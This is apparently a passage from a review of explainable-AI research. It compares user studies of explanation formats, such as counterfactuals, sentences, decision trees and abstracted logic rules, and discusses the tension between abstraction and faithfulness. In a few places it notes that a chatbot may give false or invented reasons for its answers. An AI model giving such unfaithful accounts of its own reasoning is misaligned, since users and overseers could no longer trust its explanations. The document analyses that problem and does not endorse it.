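Many user studies ask people to make a decision with a model's help, which they can do well without understanding the model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only a prediction, and others saw a prediction along with similar examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals.

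Feature scores didn't improve decisions compared with the other conditions. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy, and when the AI was right, they reduced mental effort and made people more likely to follow its advice. But people found counterfactuals less understandable, which doesn't fit well with the claim that abstraction helps comprehension, since the survey ranks counterfactuals as more abstract than feature scores. Accuracy could still rise because people who follow correct advice more often will make better decisions whether or not they understand where the advice came from.

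*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations in the form of sentences, highlighted images and decision trees. Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city, with an assistant that gave wrong directions about 30% of the time. They liked sentences best and trees least, and they accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with highlights. Trees took longest to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them. The form people preferred wasn't reliably the one that helped them perform best.

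The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and marked bad advice by including an irrelevant feature, such as the weather. The experiment therefore measured how easily people noticed this warning sign in each format. This gave the sentences an advantage that a real model's explanations would lack, because a chatbot's false account of its own answer includes no such sign.

An explanation can score better on one measure without scoring better on another. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people found a conversational guide more useful than an interface that only disclosed an explanation's scope, but not significantly easier to understand. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which counterfactuals improved measured comprehension without always making people more satisfied.

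### Taking detail out of an explanation

A sentence and a tree differ in both form and amount of detail. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, kept the form fixed and changed only the detail. They explained the answers of small logic programs. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud.

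If every flower in a collection has spiky leaves, that condition never affects the result, so "removal" drops it from the explanation. If growing in water and growing in mud lead to the same result, "clustering" merges them into "water or mud". The shorter program gives the same answers as the original for every flower in the collection.

In the experiment, 99 people studied two explained examples in each of three domains, then classified six new cases without explanations. People who had seen clustered explanations, with or without removal, were more accurate than those who had seen full ones. Those whose explanations used both clustering and removal were also significantly faster. Saribatur and colleagues credit removal for the speed, although people who had seen removal alone weren't significantly faster than those who had seen full explanations, perhaps because the removal group had only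 15 people.

The groups didn't differ significantly in confidence or in ratings of usefulness, so self-reports alone would have shown no benefit from abstraction.

This is fairly direct evidence that abstraction helps readers understand, because the shorter explanations were still correct for the cases in the test. The evidence is thin, though. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and these programs already consisted of readable rules. With a neural network, researchers would first need an accurate set of rules to shorten.

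In an earlier study, *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), people generally rated longer explanations higher than shortened ones. The explanations came from a reasoning system that draws conclusions such as "this ship is fishing illegally". The researchers shortened them by removing either repeated facts and trivial logical steps, general rules that connect facts to conclusions, or background knowledge. Participants recruited online saw a shorter and a longer version side by side and rated both. The researchers kept 111 responses.

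The complete explanation, however, did no better than the version without repetition and trivial steps, and 65% of those who compared the two said the complete one added no helpful information. One explanation of a predicted heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 25, which participants considered obvious.

People missed the general rules most. One participant found an explanation of fog "disjointed" because it listed weather conditions without the rules that explain why they cause fog. Blom and colleagues call an explanation more abstract when it has fewer causes, while in the survey, a more abstract explanation uses more general terms. By the survey's standard, removing the general rules could make an explanation less abstract, so the preference for longer explanations doesn't show that people dislike general ones.

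The rating questions also favoured longer explanations, since two of the five were about whether the explanation was complete and detailed enough. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone decide. Their result is compatible with the one from the logic programs, because people may prefer a longer explanation and still make better predictions after reading a shorter one.

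### Where faithfulness gets lost

No experiment puts all the forms on one scale of faithfulness, but individual cases can show whether abstraction and faithfulness have to move in opposite directions:

| Explanation | Abstraction | Connection to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing all the weights | lowest | a copy of the model | complete, but unreadable |
| Shapley values for the invented review | low | calculated from the model's outputs | correct total, but "but" gets the smallest score |
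| A CAGE sentence about one answer | higher | the generator sees only the answer | could be the same for a model with different reasons |
| BERT's results on HANS | high | a record of the model's answers | exact about the answers, but not about their cause |
| EC-DT's rules for a small network | highest | derived from the activity of every neuron | every prediction correct |

The CAGE sentence is less faithful than the explanations in the last two rows, although it covers only one prediction. If abstraction itself caused the loss of faithfulness, those two rows should be the least faithful. The CAGE sentence is less faithful because it is only weakly connected to the model.

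Some experiments made sentence explanations more faithful without making them less abstract. Cheah and colleagues used rewards to do this for self-explanations, and Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in descriptions of activations.

Abstraction still makes faithfulness harder to achieve. One reason is that a statement that covers more inputs needs more conditions to stay accurate. "The prediction is positive because 'handsome' is present" works for the text "handsome suspense drama", but as a rule for the whole invented classifier, it needs an exception for "but" and "unfulfilling". Similarly, EC-DT's exact rules needed more conditions than C5's approximate ones.

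The other reason abstract explanations may be less faithful on average is that their vocabulary leaves more room for undetected errors. A highlight can point only to words in the input, but a sentence or concept needs names for what happens inside the model, which a person or another model has to choose. Running the model once exposes a counterfactual that fails to flip the prediction, but a wrong or incomplete name is harder to catch.

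In the flower example, leaving out "spiky leaves" keeps the explanation faithful as long as every flower has them. If a new flower has smooth leaves, the shorter explanation could predict a scent when the original program would not. People who shorten an explanation therefore need to know which inputs it will cover, and nobody can list all the inputs that a chatbot will receive.

### Other ways to order explanations

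Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, order explanations by what they refer to. They adapt their levels from research on animal behaviour, which asks whether an animal is just reacting or acting on beliefs and desires. These are possible explanations for a self-driving car that failed to stop for a pedestrian:

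| Level | What the explanation refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | the immediate inputs | The system didn't recognise a person pushing a bicycle. |
| Disposition | the system's own goals, beliefs or memory | It was staying in the right lane because its exit was near. |
| Social | its model of what others intend | It predicted that the person would give way. |
| Cultural | its model of what others expect from it | It predicted that the person would expect the car to continue. |

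In this scheme, highlights and rules that imitate a classifier are both at the reactive level, although they are at opposite ends of the survey's ordering. Dazeley and colleagues say that most current AI systems only react to inputs, so no higher level of explanation is available for them, and that asking an ordinary classifier about its motives would be "relatively meaningless".

A higher-level explanation is therefore not necessarily less faithful. "The car slowed down because the pedestrian was about to cross" can be completely faithful if the software predicts what pedestrians will do and brakes based on that prediction, but it is false if the software has no such component. Dazeley and colleagues also want systems to explain how they produced their explanations, so that people can check whether an explanation hides the real reasons.

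Other schemes are designed around the audience. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels. The first uses algorithms and domain knowledge to keep the explanation faithful to the model. The second adds human expertise, and at the third a language model writes the text for non-experts. An explanation that is accurate at the first level can become inaccurate when the language model rewrites it. The final text needs its own test against the model being explained, because it is the only part that most people will read.

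Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, rank systems by the kind of explanation they offer. Level 0 systems give no explicit explanation. Level 1 systems give one, Level 2 adds alternatives, Level 3 takes account of what the reader knows, and Level 4 allows a conversation. They caution that the ability to hold a dialogue doesn't necessarily make a system better. A chatbot that invents reasons could reach Level 4, while a small decision tree that matches its model exactly might stay at Level 1.

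In their survey, Madsen and colleagues write that the form of an explanation should depend on the application and on who will receive it, but their ordering accounts for neither. It ranks rules above counterfactuals for every reader, although someone whose loan application was rejected may find it more useful to know one change that would reverse the decision than to know how the model treats applicants in general.
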